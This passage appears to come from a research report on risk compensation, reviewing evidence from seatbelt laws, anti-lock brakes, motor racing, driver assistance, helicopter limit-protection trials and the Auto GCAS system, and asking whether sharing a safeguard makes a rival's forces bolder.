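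They found no significant sign of this. The laws were associated with a 4 to 6% fall in deaths among car occupants. Belts saved fewer lives than the government's road-safety agency had estimated, but pedestrian and cyclist deaths did not suggest that reckless driving explained the shortfall. In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (2023), Anderson and colleagues reproduced these estimates and added 22 more years of data. They linked the stricter laws, under which police can stop a car just because someone is unbelted, to 5 to 9% fewer occupant deaths. However, this test can miss reckless driving on motorways, where a driver who goes faster mainly endangers other people in cars, and their deaths would only make belts look less effective.

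Other studies of belt laws did find the pattern Peltzman's theory predicts, and Vrolix collects many of them. Harvey and Durbin estimated that after Britain's law took effect in January 1983, casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. They cautioned that something other than the law might explain the increases. Graham, this time with William Evans, found a similar shift in American states where police could enforce the belt law only after stopping a car for something else.

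Two experiments observed driving directly. In the Netherlands, Janssen had people drive 105 kilometres of motorway, and those who normally left their belts off drove faster when they had to wear them. Streff and Geller found the same among go-kart drivers who did some laps without a belt and then put one on. In both cases, the people who sped up were new to the protection. If compensation is concentrated among new wearers, it could be real but hard to detect in a whole state's road deaths, because many drivers wore belts before the law required it.

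### Anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock braking systems (ABS) keep the wheels from locking under hard braking, so the driver can still steer. In early trials, test drivers braked from a set speed, and ABS shortened their stopping distance on wet roads. *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that such trials led to optimistic predictions, including a forecast that severe crashes in Germany would fall by 10 to 15% if every car had ABS.

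For *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to taxis with or without anti-lock brakes (ABS). They collected accident records for 1981 to 1983 and data on acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. According to Vrolix, the ABS taxis had slightly more accidents, though the difference was not statistically significant. Drivers with ABS went faster, turned more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and more often forced someone to act swiftly to avoid a collision. Aschenbrenner and Biehl thought inattention was one of six ways in which the drivers were offsetting the added safety.

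This is the best-designed study in the field. Because assignment was random, the result can't be due to bold drivers choosing cars with better brakes. The accident figures are less conclusive than the driving figures, since in one city's taxi fleet chance could easily hide an improvement of 10 to 15%. A 100% offset is therefore possible but not established.

In Oslo, Sagberg and colleagues (1997) filmed 213 taxis on the way to the airport and gave the drivers a questionnaire when they arrived. Taxis with ABS followed the vehicle in front by 2.2 seconds on average, and those without by 2.8, a difference of about 13 metres at 80 kilometres an hour. The researchers found no difference in speed, perhaps because the traffic was too dense for drivers to choose their own, and no such effect for airbags. The study did not assign drivers to cars, so those who like to follow closely may have bought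 newer or better equipped taxis.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) studied private motorists in real traffic and found that drivers with ABS did not go faster, accelerate harder or press the brake pedal harder than drivers without it. In a separate study of speeds on public roads, NHTSA again found no adaptation and concluded that riskier driving could not explain an apparent rise in single-vehicle crashes among ABS cars. These results conflict with the higher speeds in Munich, but not with the Oslo results, where the difference was in following distance. Taxi drivers also have more to gain from saving time than most private motorists do.

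Researchers can easily mistake other effects for risk compensation in crash statistics for ABS. Evans and Gerrish (1996) examined two-vehicle crashes in five American states. On wet roads, an ABS car was 32% less likely to run into the vehicle ahead, but its risk of being struck from behind was 30% higher. That increase could have happened without bolder driving, because a car that stops shorter gives the car behind less room. On dry roads, however, ABS cars were 23% more likely to run into a moving vehicle ahead, which does suggest higher speeds or shorter gaps. TRL, a British transport research organisation, found more accidents among older men and women driving ABS cars, and suggested that some people cannot benefit from the brakes, possibly because they do not press the pedal hard enough.

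Safety equipment can also change who is harmed. Farmer and colleagues (1997) found that cars with ABS were involved in fewer crashes that killed pedestrians, cyclists or people in other vehicles, but in more that killed their own occupants. Peltzman reported the reverse for the 1960s equipment. A state worried about spillover accidents would prefer the ABS pattern, in which outsiders become safer even if the user does not.

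### Motor racing

Racing drivers, like armed forces, take risks to beat an opponent, while motorists do so to save a little time. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, studied NASCAR, the main American stock-car series. Sobel told Insurance Journal (*Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor*, 2007) that they could follow "the same drivers, on the same tracks" as the cars became safer. Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) reports that the study covered 1972 to 1993 and that its main result was about 2% more reckless driving for every 10% improvement in safety. Injuries still fell, although five drivers with long careers, among them Richard Petty, had more accidents as their cars improved.

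If "10% safer" means a crash is 10% less likely to injure the driver, and 2% more recklessness means 2% more crashes, then injuries fall by 8.2% instead of 10%, so recklessness offsets 18% of the benefit. *Safer cars and offsetting behaviour* (2014) reports a later study by Maness of 662 races between 1994 and 2013, in which a 10% improvement in safety led to up to 3.8% more recklessness. On the same assumptions, that would offset at most 34% of the benefit.

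Racing itself also changed over these decades. Frick and Humphreys (2011), in *Prize Structure and Performance*, report that the average purse rose from $430,000 in 1976 to $5.43 million in 2006, in constant dollars, and that the average field grew from about 35 cars to 43. Richer prizes and more crowded tracks could make racing rougher even without safer cars.

Pope and Tollison (2010), in *"Rubbin' Is Racin'"*, studied a more abrupt change, NASCAR's requirement that every driver wear a restraint that stops the head from snapping forward in a crash. Serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared, but the number of accidents per race rose, as did the danger to spectators and pit crews. Because every driver had to wear the restraint, the study had no unprotected group for comparison. NASCAR also tightened its rules on belts and seats and installed softer barriers in the same period, after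 the driver Dale Earnhardt died in a crash in 2001, so the extra accidents may be a response to all of these changes together.

In Formula One the offset seems to have been much larger. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that, over the 1963 to 1973 seasons, safety changes left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. That matches the invented contest in which both forces received the safeguard. NASCAR's offset was far smaller, probably because a crash there usually loses the driver the race as well as risking injury. A neck brace doesn't protect the car, so the driver still has a strong reason to avoid crashing. In 1960s Formula One, fear of death may have been a larger part of what restrained drivers, which would explain why reducing that fear had such a large effect.

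Race organisers also responded to safety improvements. In 2010 NASCAR relaxed its rules to let drivers race more aggressively, and its spokesman told ABC News' *The New NASCAR* that this was "a result of the safety efforts" of the preceding years.

### Driver assistance

Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to keep a chosen distance from the one in front. In a simulator study by Hoedemaeker and Brookhuis, *Behavioural adaptation to driving with an adaptive cruise control (ACC)*, people using it drove faster, came closer to the vehicle ahead and braked harder. Vrolix describes a road trial by Ward and colleagues that also found higher speeds and shorter gaps, as well as poorer lane-keeping and more failures to give way. Stanton and colleagues found no difference in speed or following distance.

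But when the system failed in their experiment, four of the twelve drivers hit the car in front. Nilsson's simulator drivers knew that the system could not detect stationary objects, but they still braked too late for a stationary queue and hit it more often than unassisted drivers did. Rudin-Brown and Parker asked 18 drivers on a closed test track to press the brake when the lead car's brake lights came on. The drivers responded within a safe time about a third less often with the system switched on. These failures look like complacency rather than risk compensation.

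All of these experiments date from 2004 or earlier. They used small groups, simulators or prototypes, and none measured crash rates in everyday traffic, so they are weak evidence about the assistance systems in today's cars. Unlike cruise control, automatic emergency braking does nothing until a collision is imminent, so drivers get little daily experience of being able to go faster or look away. Compensation should therefore be smaller than for cruise control, although drivers who know their car has emergency braking may still rely on it. Auto GCAS also intervenes only at the last moment, so emergency braking is a closer civilian parallel to it than cruise control is.

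### What makes a large offset likely

In his lecture, Hedlund identified four influences on compensation: whether people notice the measure, whether it affects them, whether they have a motive to change their behaviour and whether they are free to do so. Vrolix also reports six factors proposed by the Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik, which overlap with Hedlund's.

People rarely adjust to a safeguard that they do not notice. Drivers notice improved brakes whenever they stop, but they do not see an airbag until it inflates. In an armed force, a crew may never notice software that silently blocks unsafe commands, but the officers who bought it know it is there, and the staff can see accidents falling. Headquarters can therefore adjust to the software even if the crew does not, for example by allowing the squadron to fly lower.

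Elvik also expects more compensation for measures that prevent accidents than for those that make them less harmful. The Oslo results support this, since ABS affected following distance and airbags did not. The racing studies fit less well. A neck restraint only reduces injuries, yet accidents rose after its introduction, and the Formula One drivers responded more strongly when the chance of dying in a given accident fell. American insurance data also showed more injury claims for some car models after they gained airbags, but only in some years. Compensation may depend more on whether a safeguard removes the loss people feared than on whether it prevents the accident. An ejection seat saves the pilot but not the aircraft, so it should embolden an air force short of pilots more than one short of aircraft.

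The distinction still matters to a donor. A device that only protects the rival's own crew prevents no collisions, so even a slight increase in the crew's boldness would cause more accidents that harm others, as happened to spectators and pit crews at NASCAR races. A device that prevents collisions leaves the donor safer unless the rival's added boldness cancels the whole gain.

The evidence on rewards is more consistent, though part of it comes from a study unrelated to safety devices. Frick and Humphreys analysed 1,114 NASCAR races and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the spread of prizes raised the winner's average speed by about 2.5 miles an hour. Taxi drivers, who can turn saved time into fares, showed clearer changes with ABS than the American motorists did. Military units may have only a weak incentive to take more risk until a war begins, as the comparison of aircraft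 carriers in peace and war suggested.

Commanders, like NASCAR's rule-makers, meet Hedlund's last condition, freedom to respond, more than the soldiers under them do. Elvik adds that people compensate more if they had already been holding back because of the danger, as drivers do on a narrow road before it is widened. The same was true of developers operating well below their performance boundary in the models of AI competition. An air force can compensate in this way if it has set a generous minimum height for safety, but not if it already flies as low as its tactics require.

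### What civilian data cannot show about war

In the racing studies, every competitor received the new protection. Nobody measured how much more often a protected driver beats an unprotected one, which a state would need to know before giving a safeguard to its rival. The Munich study compared drivers with and without the device, but those drivers were not competing with each other.

Civilian drivers also face no enemy fire. For a pilot, flying lower raises the risk of hitting the ground but may reduce the risk of being seen and shot down. A safeguard against hitting the ground could therefore lead pilots to fly lower and be safer overall, even if they have more accidents. The safeguard would look like a failure if judged only by the number of accidents, although the pilots and the air force would be better off and their opponent worse off.

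Traffic researchers can detect changes of a few per cent in crash rates because crashes are common. A military accident serious enough to start a war may happen once in a generation or not at all. Nobody could tell from so few accidents whether a safeguard had made the next one more or less likely, so a state that shared the safeguard would have to judge from changes in how the rival's forces operate.

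## Simulator and flight-test experiments on limit protection

In a simulator or an instrumented aircraft, experimenters can record how hard a pilot flies and how close the aircraft comes to its limits. Most of the traffic researchers had to infer boldness from accident counts. Many of these experiments concern flight envelope protection, flight-control software that stops a pilot's commands from taking the aircraft past its structural or aerodynamic limits. The engineers who develop this software openly hope that pilots will fly harder, whereas regulators who required seat belts did not want people to drive faster.

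### How the software limits a command

An aircraft needs lift greater than its weight to turn tightly or pull out of a dive. The ratio of lift to weight is called the load factor and is measured in g. Too high a load factor can bend or break the airframe. To get more lift at a given speed, the pilot raises the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air. Beyond a critical angle, the wing stalls and the pilot may lose control. With mechanical controls, a fighter pilot must avoid exceeding both limits by feel and by glancing at instruments, while also watching the enemy.

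In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the stick sends an electrical signal to a computer instead of moving the control surfaces directly. The computer reads the pilot's pull as a request for a certain load factor. It works out the highest load factor the wing can produce at the current speed without stalling, looks up the highest the structure can bear, and carries out the smallest of the three. In simplified form:

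$$n_{\text{command}}=\min\left(n_{\text{pilot}},\;n_{\text{structure}},\;(V/V_s)^2\right)$$

Here $V$ is the aircraft's speed and $V_s$ is the speed at which it stalls in level flight. The ratio is squared because lift at a given angle of attack grows with the square of speed. Suppose the stall speed is 120 knots, the structure can bear 7 g, and the pilot pulls the stick all the way back, commanding 9 g. At 240 knots the computer limits the command to 4 g, because the wing would stall above that. At 360 knots the wing could produce 9 g, but the computer allows only 7 g to protect the structure. The computer repeats the calculation many times a second. Real systems also account for the weapons on board and how quickly the aircraft is approaching a limit.

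Some fighters could not fly without such a computer. When a gust lifts the nose of a stable aircraft, the resulting force pushes it back down. Designers of fighters such as the American F-16 moved the balance point backwards so that the aircraft would turn more readily and use less lift to stay level. This made the aircraft unstable, so a gust that lifts the nose produces a force that lifts it further. In the most unstable designs, the error doubles within a fraction of a second, and the computer has to correct it faster than any pilot could. The computer also has to limit the angle of attack, because beyond a certain angle the control surfaces are too weak to bring the nose back down.

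This is the designer's response to a safeguard, and researchers cannot measure it by switching the software off, because the aircraft would crash. Helicopters are easier to study because pilots can fly most of them with or without limit protection.

### The Bedford trials

Engineers call it "carefree handling" when pilots can move the controls as hard as they like without watching the limits. Padfield and Bradley, in *In-Flight Simulation of High Agility through Active Control*, describe its purpose as the safe use of the whole operational flight envelope. Padfield, Lappos and Hodgkinson give the argument for it in *The Impact of Flying Qualities on Helicopter Operational Agility*: "if high performance is dangerous to use, then most pilots will avoid using it".

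Padfield and colleagues report flight trials at Bedford, a British government research site, that measured how much performance pilots leave unused. Test pilots flew Lynx and Puma helicopters, loaded lightly to imitate the extra power of future types, and made quick sideways and forward moves from one hover to another. The experimenters asked for three levels of aggression, defined by how fast the pilots moved the controls and by a maximum tilt of 10, 20 or 30 degrees. They calculated an "agility factor" by dividing the ideal time for each manoeuvre by the time the pilot took.

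The ideal time assumes that the helicopter reaches its maximum acceleration instantly, holds it for half the manoeuvre and then reverses it. For a sidestep of length $S$ and a maximum acceleration $c$, that gives

$$T_{\text{ideal}}=2\sqrt{S/c}$$

A 100-foot sidestep at 0.58 g should take 4.6 seconds. The agility factor is the ideal time for a manoeuvre divided by the actual time, and the best factors were 0.6 to 0.7 in the Lynx and 0.5 to 0.6 in the Puma. This sidestep would take 6.6 seconds at a factor of 0.7 and 9.2 seconds at 0.5. When pilots flew at their fastest, they rated the handling on the border between acceptable only in emergencies and never acceptable. They had little or no attention to spare, or they could not hold the required flight path.

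The pilots therefore had a reason to hold back, which is the condition under which Elvik expected road users to compensate most. However, caution explains only part of the unused performance. Padfield and colleagues list reluctance to use maximum performance, either for lack of carefree handling or for fear of hitting the ground, alongside slow control response, drag and errors of judgement. Their own arithmetic for a simple roll shows how much the machine contributes. If the pilot holds the control over for $t$ seconds and the helicopter responds with a bandwidth of $\omega$ (a measure of how quickly it follows the controls), the agility factor is about

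$$\frac{\omega t}{\omega t+3}$$

With $t=1$ and a bandwidth of 3.5 radians per second, the minimum in the American military standard of the time, even a pilot with no worry about limits would reach a factor of only about 0.5. A factor of 0.75 would require about 8 radians per second. Software that removed every worry about limits would not fix a helicopter's slow response.

The Lynx and Puma flights also did not compare flying with and without protection. Other researchers at Bedford came closer to that comparison in simulator trials reported in 1992. They gave pilots aids for staying within a helicopter's limits, including visual displays, sounds, forces felt through the controls, and software that intervened directly. The displays, sounds and forces helped somewhat, and direct intervention helped more. With a combination of these aids, pilots could use the helicopter's full performance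 at a low workload without exceeding its limits.

Bedford's Advanced Flight Simulator could give pilots a fairly convincing sense of movement. According to *The European ACT Programme* (Schimke, Guyomard and colleagues, 1992), it could move the cockpit up to 5 metres up or down and 4 metres to either side. But a pilot who hits the ground in a simulator is unhurt, and the people running a trial choose the manoeuvres. Such trials can establish that protection makes pilots complete a set task faster or with fewer mistakes, but not how much of the new performance a squadron would use in routine flying or whether its commander would plan harder missions.

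### The American cueing flights

A system can also warn pilots through the stick and leave the decision to them. Software predicts when the helicopter will reach a limit, such as the maximum torque on its transmission, and calculates which control position would take it there. Motors then make the stick harder to move near that position. The pilot can feel the limit without looking down, and can still push through it in an emergency.

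Boeing (2012) reported seven test flights of such a system in December 2011 on an H-6, a small scout and attack helicopter. The company promised that the system would improve both manoeuvrability and safety while reducing workload and operating costs. It also expected crews to operate better in poor visibility, which would widen the operating envelope as well as make flying inside it safer. The same programme later tested the technology on two much larger helicopters, the AH-64 Apache and the MH-47G Chinook.

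*Carefree Maneuvering via Tactile Cueing Flight Demonstrations* (Kashawlic, Enns and colleagues, 2016) reports results from all three aircraft. The same basic algorithms worked on each, despite large differences in size and control systems. In simulation and in flight, the tactile cues significantly improved every kind of measure used: mission productivity, handling, workload, performance and safety. A companion paper on the Apache, *Design and Flight Test of an Adaptive Vehicle Management System* (2016), also reports significant gains in productivity, workload, performance and handling.

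Safety and performance both improved, which suggests that harder flying offset less than 100% of the cues' safety benefit while making the aircraft more useful in combat. If pilots had used the cues only to avoid breaking limits, safety would have improved and performance would have stayed about the same, whereas safety would not have improved if they had used the whole benefit to fly harder.

Another explanation is that a pilot who no longer has to watch the torque gauge can keep looking outside, and so may fly both faster and more safely without accepting more risk. In that case the cues improve performance directly rather than through risk compensation. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to let pilots choose their own height and speed, and compare their choices with the cues on and off. Limit cueing looks like a poor candidate for a donor who hopes to share a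 safeguard without improving performance, because it helps even pilots who have not become bolder.

### An opponent determines how much envelope is useful

A safeguard that lets pilots use more of the flight envelope adds to combat power only if they need it. Whalley (1993), in *A Piloted Simulation Investigation of the Normal Load Factor and Longitudinal Thrust*, tested how much they need in simulated air combat between helicopters. Four experienced American test pilots flew in NASA's Vertical Motion Simulator against a computer-controlled opponent that could sustain 3.5 g. Their own helicopter's sustained limit varied between runs from 1.5 to 5 g, and they were not told which version they were flying. They could exceed that limit by a third for short periods. In each 25-second fight, the pilots had to keep a gun sight on the target, and four continuous seconds counted as the desired performance.

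In versions limited to less than 3 g, the pilots used all the sustained capability they had and often reached the short-term limit as well. One pilot flying the 2 g version said he told himself not to pull any harder. In versions with 3 g or more, the pilots never reached the short-term limit, and with 4 or 5 g they rarely used all the sustained capability. Time on target improved up to about 3.5 g and then levelled off. The pilots' ratings became slightly worse at 5 g because the aircraft tended to oscillate around the target, probably as a result of how the simulation modelled its response.

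Two of the pilots then fought a weaker opponent that could sustain only 2 g, and found that 2 g was enough for them too. Pilots wanted roughly as much manoeuvrability as the enemy had, so the value of an extra margin depended on the opponent, as it did with the patrol boats.

Whalley varied the aircraft's capability, not its protection, so the experiment does not measure how pilots respond to a safeguard. It does suggest that a recipient with less capable aircraft would benefit most. Protection that lets pilots use the last half g of a 2.5 g helicopter should help a good deal against a 3.5 g enemy, but much less if the helicopter can already sustain 5 g. The simulator also rewarded aggression more than war would. The scoring favoured close pursuit, the tasks prevented pilots from keeping their distance as they would with missiles, and nobody could die. A real crew might give up a few seconds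 on target to stay further from the trees.

### When the protection fails

A pilot who flies closer to the limits has less room to recover if the protection stops working. Padfield and Bradley describe a simulator study of this problem, done to prepare for a Lynx with full electronic control. One pilot flew through the experimental computer while a second, the safety pilot, stood ready to disconnect it and take over. The experimenters injected 61 failures, in which the computer suddenly drove one or more controls to the end of their travel.

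Safety pilots always disconnected the computer within 0.3 seconds when they could do it by pushing against the stick, but took up to a second with a button. Even after a quick disconnection, the helicopter could exceed its limits. In the worst turn, it lost 63 feet, and the safety pilot had to exceed the load limit, reaching 3 g, to avoid hitting the ground. Software that rigidly enforced the limit would have prevented that recovery, which is an argument for cues that a pilot can override.

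The study used an imperfect model of the Lynx and may have missed the worst cases, but it showed that failures near the edge of the flight envelope take the aircraft past its limits very quickly. An air force that uses limit protection to fly lower benefits in normal operation, but a failure becomes more dangerous. A state that received such software from a rival would also have to trust that the donor could not make it fail.

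Test organisations use rules to limit this danger. Germany's BO 105 research helicopter had only one electronic control channel, with a safety pilot as back-up. According to Schimke and colleagues, when a pilot was flying it through the electronics, it had to stay at least 50 feet above the ground in a hover and 100 feet in forward flight. The same organisation might lower those heights if the system were more reliable.

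Failure monitors pose a related problem because they can have trouble distinguishing a computer fault that slams a control to one side from a pilot's violent but deliberate turn. With a low alarm threshold, the monitor interrupts hard flying, and with a high one, it reacts late to a real fault. Padfield and Bradley report that engineers on one American research helicopter chose thresholds that permitted moderately aggressive flying. Designers of software monitors for learned controllers face the same choice, and a force preparing for combat has a reason to prefer the higher threshold.

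### Collision alerts on parallel approaches

Airports with two parallel runways could handle more traffic in poor visibility if aircraft could safely approach side by side. When the runways are close together, a pilot who strays off course may leave the neighbouring crew only seconds to react. An alerting system that reliably commands an escape manoeuvre might therefore allow aircraft to approach closer together. The authority that sets the spacing would then use the added safety to move more aircraft, much as a commander might use it to fly more sorties.

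The plan depends on pilots following the system's commands. *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands* (Pritchett and Hansman, 1997) describes an earlier simulator experiment in which a collision-avoidance system significantly reduced how often aircraft came too close. But pilots did not follow the system in 40% of approaches, and aircraft came too close more often in those approaches than in the others. Airline pilots surveyed about a standard collision-avoidance system in service also reported deliberately not following the commanded manoeuvre in 24.7% of cases.

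Pritchett and Hansman then tested whether people would respond more as the alerting system's designers expected if they could see why the alarm was sounding. The twelve participants were three qualified flight instructors, six people with some flying experience and three students with none, so the group did not represent airline crews. Each participant completed 36 runs, which combined three displays, three alert conditions and four traffic scenarios. In each run, they had to indicate when the aircraft on the neighbouring approach was veering towards them, but they did not have to obey the alerts.

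One display added a forbidden strip between the two approach paths. This simple rule matched how people in the earlier experiment had judged the danger. Another display showed a more effective warning boundary, developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which changed as the other aircraft moved. Without automatic alerts, when the display showed a rule, people reacted significantly closer to the moment that rule would have triggered. With automatic alerts based on the MIT rule, they reacted fastest when they could see its boundary, but their reactions varied too much for the difference to be statistically significant. Even with that display, people did not consistently choose strategies that would avoid a collision.

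The pilots in this experiment did not choose how close to fly, so it did not test whether alerts make pilots bolder. It shows instead that a safeguard can fall short because people who distrust it do not use it as its designers assumed. This becomes dangerous when an organisation bases new rules on the designers' figures. Suppose an alert prevents 90% of collisions if pilots obey it, and an authority reduces the spacing so much that collisions would be ten times as frequent without alerts. If pilots always obey, collisions are as frequent as they were with the old spacing and no alerts. If pilots obey in only 60% of cases, and the alert does no good in the rest, it prevents 54% of collisions, and they become 4.6 times as frequent as under those original conditions.

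The figures for spacing and alert effectiveness are invented, and pilots who ignore a command may still avoid the other aircraft in their own way. But the same arithmetic applies wherever a commander relaxes a rule after seeing a safeguard do well in tests. A system that takes control itself, like Auto GCAS, doesn't depend on pilots obeying commands, though they must still be willing to leave it on.

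### Identification aids on rifles

Soldiers sometimes shoot their own side because they cannot tell who is in front of them. One proposed remedy puts an interrogator on the rifle and a transponder on each friendly soldier's helmet. The interrogator sends a signal, and if a transponder replies, the system identifies the target as a friend. If there is no reply, the target is unknown and may be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder has failed.

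Shooters have good reason to fire more readily at a target that does not answer. Suppose half the people a soldier meets are friends and half are enemies, friends' transponders answer 80% of the time, and enemies never answer. Without transponders, a person in the distance has a 50% chance of being an enemy. With them, a person who does not answer has an 83% chance, because most of the friends have identified themselves. If the transponders answer only 60% of the time, the chance is 71%. Extra readiness to fire at targets that do not answer is therefore partly a correct use of information, but it becomes dangerous when soldiers treat "unknown" as "enemy".

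The offset depends on how much less carefully soldiers look when they have the aid. If soldiers without it mistakenly fire at 10% of the friends they meet, transponders that answer 80% of the time should cut that share to 2%, provided soldiers look just as carefully as before. If they instead fire at a quarter of the friends whose transponders don't answer, the share falls only to 5%, an offset of 37.5%. If they fire at half of them, the aid saves nobody. In each case, they may also be shooting at real enemies sooner.

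Laboratory researchers have used a measure called response bias to study how far people rely on such an aid. It separates a person's general readiness to shoot from the ability to tell friend from enemy, because someone who fires too readily can make as many mistakes as someone who identifies targets poorly. Some of these experiments tell participants how reliable the aid is, to see whether they adjust their readiness to shoot accordingly. In principle this is a good test for compensation, since the experimenter can calculate how readily a person should fire and compare that with how readily they do.

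*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* moved the question from the laboratory to a firing range. Twelve American military police soldiers fired live ammunition under time pressure, wearing goggles that let through different amounts of light. Their M16 rifles carried an identification aid that was right either every time or 60% of the time. Both visibility and the aid's reliability had significant effects. The effect of reliability does not by itself show that soldiers became readier to fire at unmarked targets, because an unreliable aid can lead a soldier to shoot a friend it failed to mark but can also make him hesitate over an enemy. *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues, 2018) later examined the same problem for headsets that draw cues over a soldier's view.

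A soldier in combat, unlike a volunteer on a range, can be shot while waiting for a second look, and would probably be quicker to treat an unmarked figure as an enemy. Rules of engagement may matter even more. If headquarters believed that every friendly soldier carried a working transponder, it could permit fire at any unmarked figure, even at distances where nobody can make out a uniform. The force would then fight at longer range and kill more friendly soldiers whose transponders had failed.

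## Automatic ground collision avoidance in service

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has protected pilots in ordinary American squadrons since 2014, so it comes closer to a field test of a military safeguard than the simulator trials, in which nobody could die and the experimenters decided what the pilots flew. It prevents what the US Air Force calls controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. In 2003 the US Secretary of Defense ordered the armed forces to halve fatal aircraft accidents. *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)* (Trombetta, 2016) reports that a safety council formed in response concluded that training had reduced these crashes as far as it could, and that only a technical solution would reduce them further.

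### How the system decides to take over

The computer needs the aircraft's position, the shape of the surrounding ground and how sharply the aircraft can climb. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, it uses satellite navigation and a digital terrain map, and scans the terrain around the aircraft's present and projected positions. It continually compares that terrain with the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery, and does not intervene as long as the recovery would clear the ground with time to spare.

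The system takes control 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery could still succeed, according to *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* by Koltai, Ho and colleagues. The computer then rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and hands control back once the danger has passed. It needs no action from the pilot, who may be unconscious. A conscious pilot can override the manoeuvre, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, and can also switch the system off beforehand. Two chevrons on the transparent display in front of the pilot move towards each other as the aircraft nears the trigger point, so an attentive pilot can see a takeover coming. The Aviationist's *F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system* describes a related recovery system that the pilot activates.

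Auto GCAS is a simple case of runtime assurance in which the pilot is the controller being monitored. Flight envelope protection differs in that it would not stop a pilot from flying a fully controlled aircraft into a hill.

The height at which the computer takes over depends on the speed and the angle of the dive. An aircraft that pulls up at $n$ g follows a curve with a radius of about $V^2/(g(n-1))$, where $V$ is its speed and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. If it starts in a dive at angle $\gamma$, and the computer acts $\tau$ seconds before the last possible moment, the takeover height over flat ground is roughly

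$$h=\frac{V^2}{g(n-1)}(1-\cos\gamma)+\tau V\sin\gamma$$

The first term is the height lost in the pull-up, and the second is the height lost in $\tau$ seconds of diving. At 900 kilometres an hour and 5 g, the formula gives these heights for the actual margin of 1.5 seconds and for an invented margin of 5 seconds:

| Dive angle | Takeover height, 1.5 seconds | Takeover height, 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
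| Level flight | 0 m | 0 m |
| 10° | 90 m | 240 m |
| 30° | 400 m | 840 m |

A real system has to act somewhat higher, because the aircraft needs time to roll upright and build up to 5 g, and because terrain maps contain errors.

### Why the margin is so thin

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the designers' three principles in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede, avoid collision. Avoiding collisions is the system's purpose, but ranking it last makes sense because pilots would switch off a system that often interrupted them. A pilot whose aircraft suddenly rolls upright and climbs during an attack loses the target and may become visible to the enemy.

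The Air Force had already tried systems that only gave a warning. Their false alarms made pilots trust them less, and they worked only if the pilot was awake, understood the warning and flew the right escape, none of which an automatic recovery requires. But a false alarm is worse for the pilot when the computer takes the controls than when it sounds a buzzer, so the designers had to be more careful about when the system would act.

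To find out how late the automatic takeover should come, test pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they reached their own comfort threshold. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The designers used the results to set what they called a nuisance budget, the time between the point where a pilot would no longer resent a takeover and the point where the hardest possible pull-up would only just clear the ground. This is the source of the 1.5 seconds. Lyons and colleagues add that a recovery had to be aggressive as well as late, using much of the aircraft's manoeuvring ability, and that the same timing rule could apply to every type of aircraft.

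Earlier designers had defined a nuisance activation by height above the ground. A system that took over whenever the aircraft dropped below 150 metres would interrupt every pilot who deliberately flew level at 100 metres. A trigger based on time can avoid interrupting that pilot, because an aircraft flying level over flat ground is not about to hit it.

Choosing a thin margin leaves pilots free to fly low and aggressively. A pilot who dives at 30° and plans to start pulling out at 600 metres would never notice a system with a margin of 1.5 seconds. With a margin of 5 seconds, the computer would take over at 840 metres, before the pilot planned to pull out. A wide margin would in effect impose a minimum height, so pilots could not respond to the safeguard by diving lower. The thin margin does not stop them until they are closer to the ground than the test pilots were willing to go. Pilots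 told Koltai and colleagues that the system does not act sooner than they would themselves.

The need for funding may have pushed the programme in the same direction. Koltai and colleagues learned in interviews that combat systems often get funding ahead of safety systems, and that some decision-makers still believed good pilots do not crash, a view expressed in the claim that such crashes "weed out the weak". The system's promoters therefore told officials and pilots that it improved combat performance as well as safety. Their pitch is evidence of what they thought would persuade people, but it does not show that the system improved combat performance.

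Large aircraft cannot use the F-16's recovery because they climb too slowly. Trombetta helped test an alternative on a Learjet, using simulated terrain. The software predicts three or five escape paths, some with turns. It takes control only when every path would hit the ground within a safety margin, and then flies the one with the most time left. Here too the software acts only when the pilot has almost run out of choices, although a transport crew has less need than a fighter pilot to fly close to hills.

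### The record of saves

Lockheed Martin, which developed Auto GCAS with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA, cites Air Force statistics that attribute 75% of F-16 pilot deaths and 26% of aircraft losses to ground collisions. Weber (2024) repeats these figures for the laboratory in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. In an earlier article, the laboratory gave the same share of deaths but attributed roughly half of all F-16 losses to ground collisions. The 26% figure may cover other types of aircraft or different years.

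The count of saves has risen slowly:

- In August 2016, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the system had saved four pilots.
- In August 2020, Defense One's *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020), a sponsored article, gave nine F-16s and 10 pilots.
- The Air Force Research Laboratory counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, the latest of them rescued in July 2020.
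- The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page, raises the total to 11 aircraft and 12 pilots.
- Lockheed Martin's page, also undated, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The head of the company's Israeli branch used the same figures, with the words "at least", in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*.

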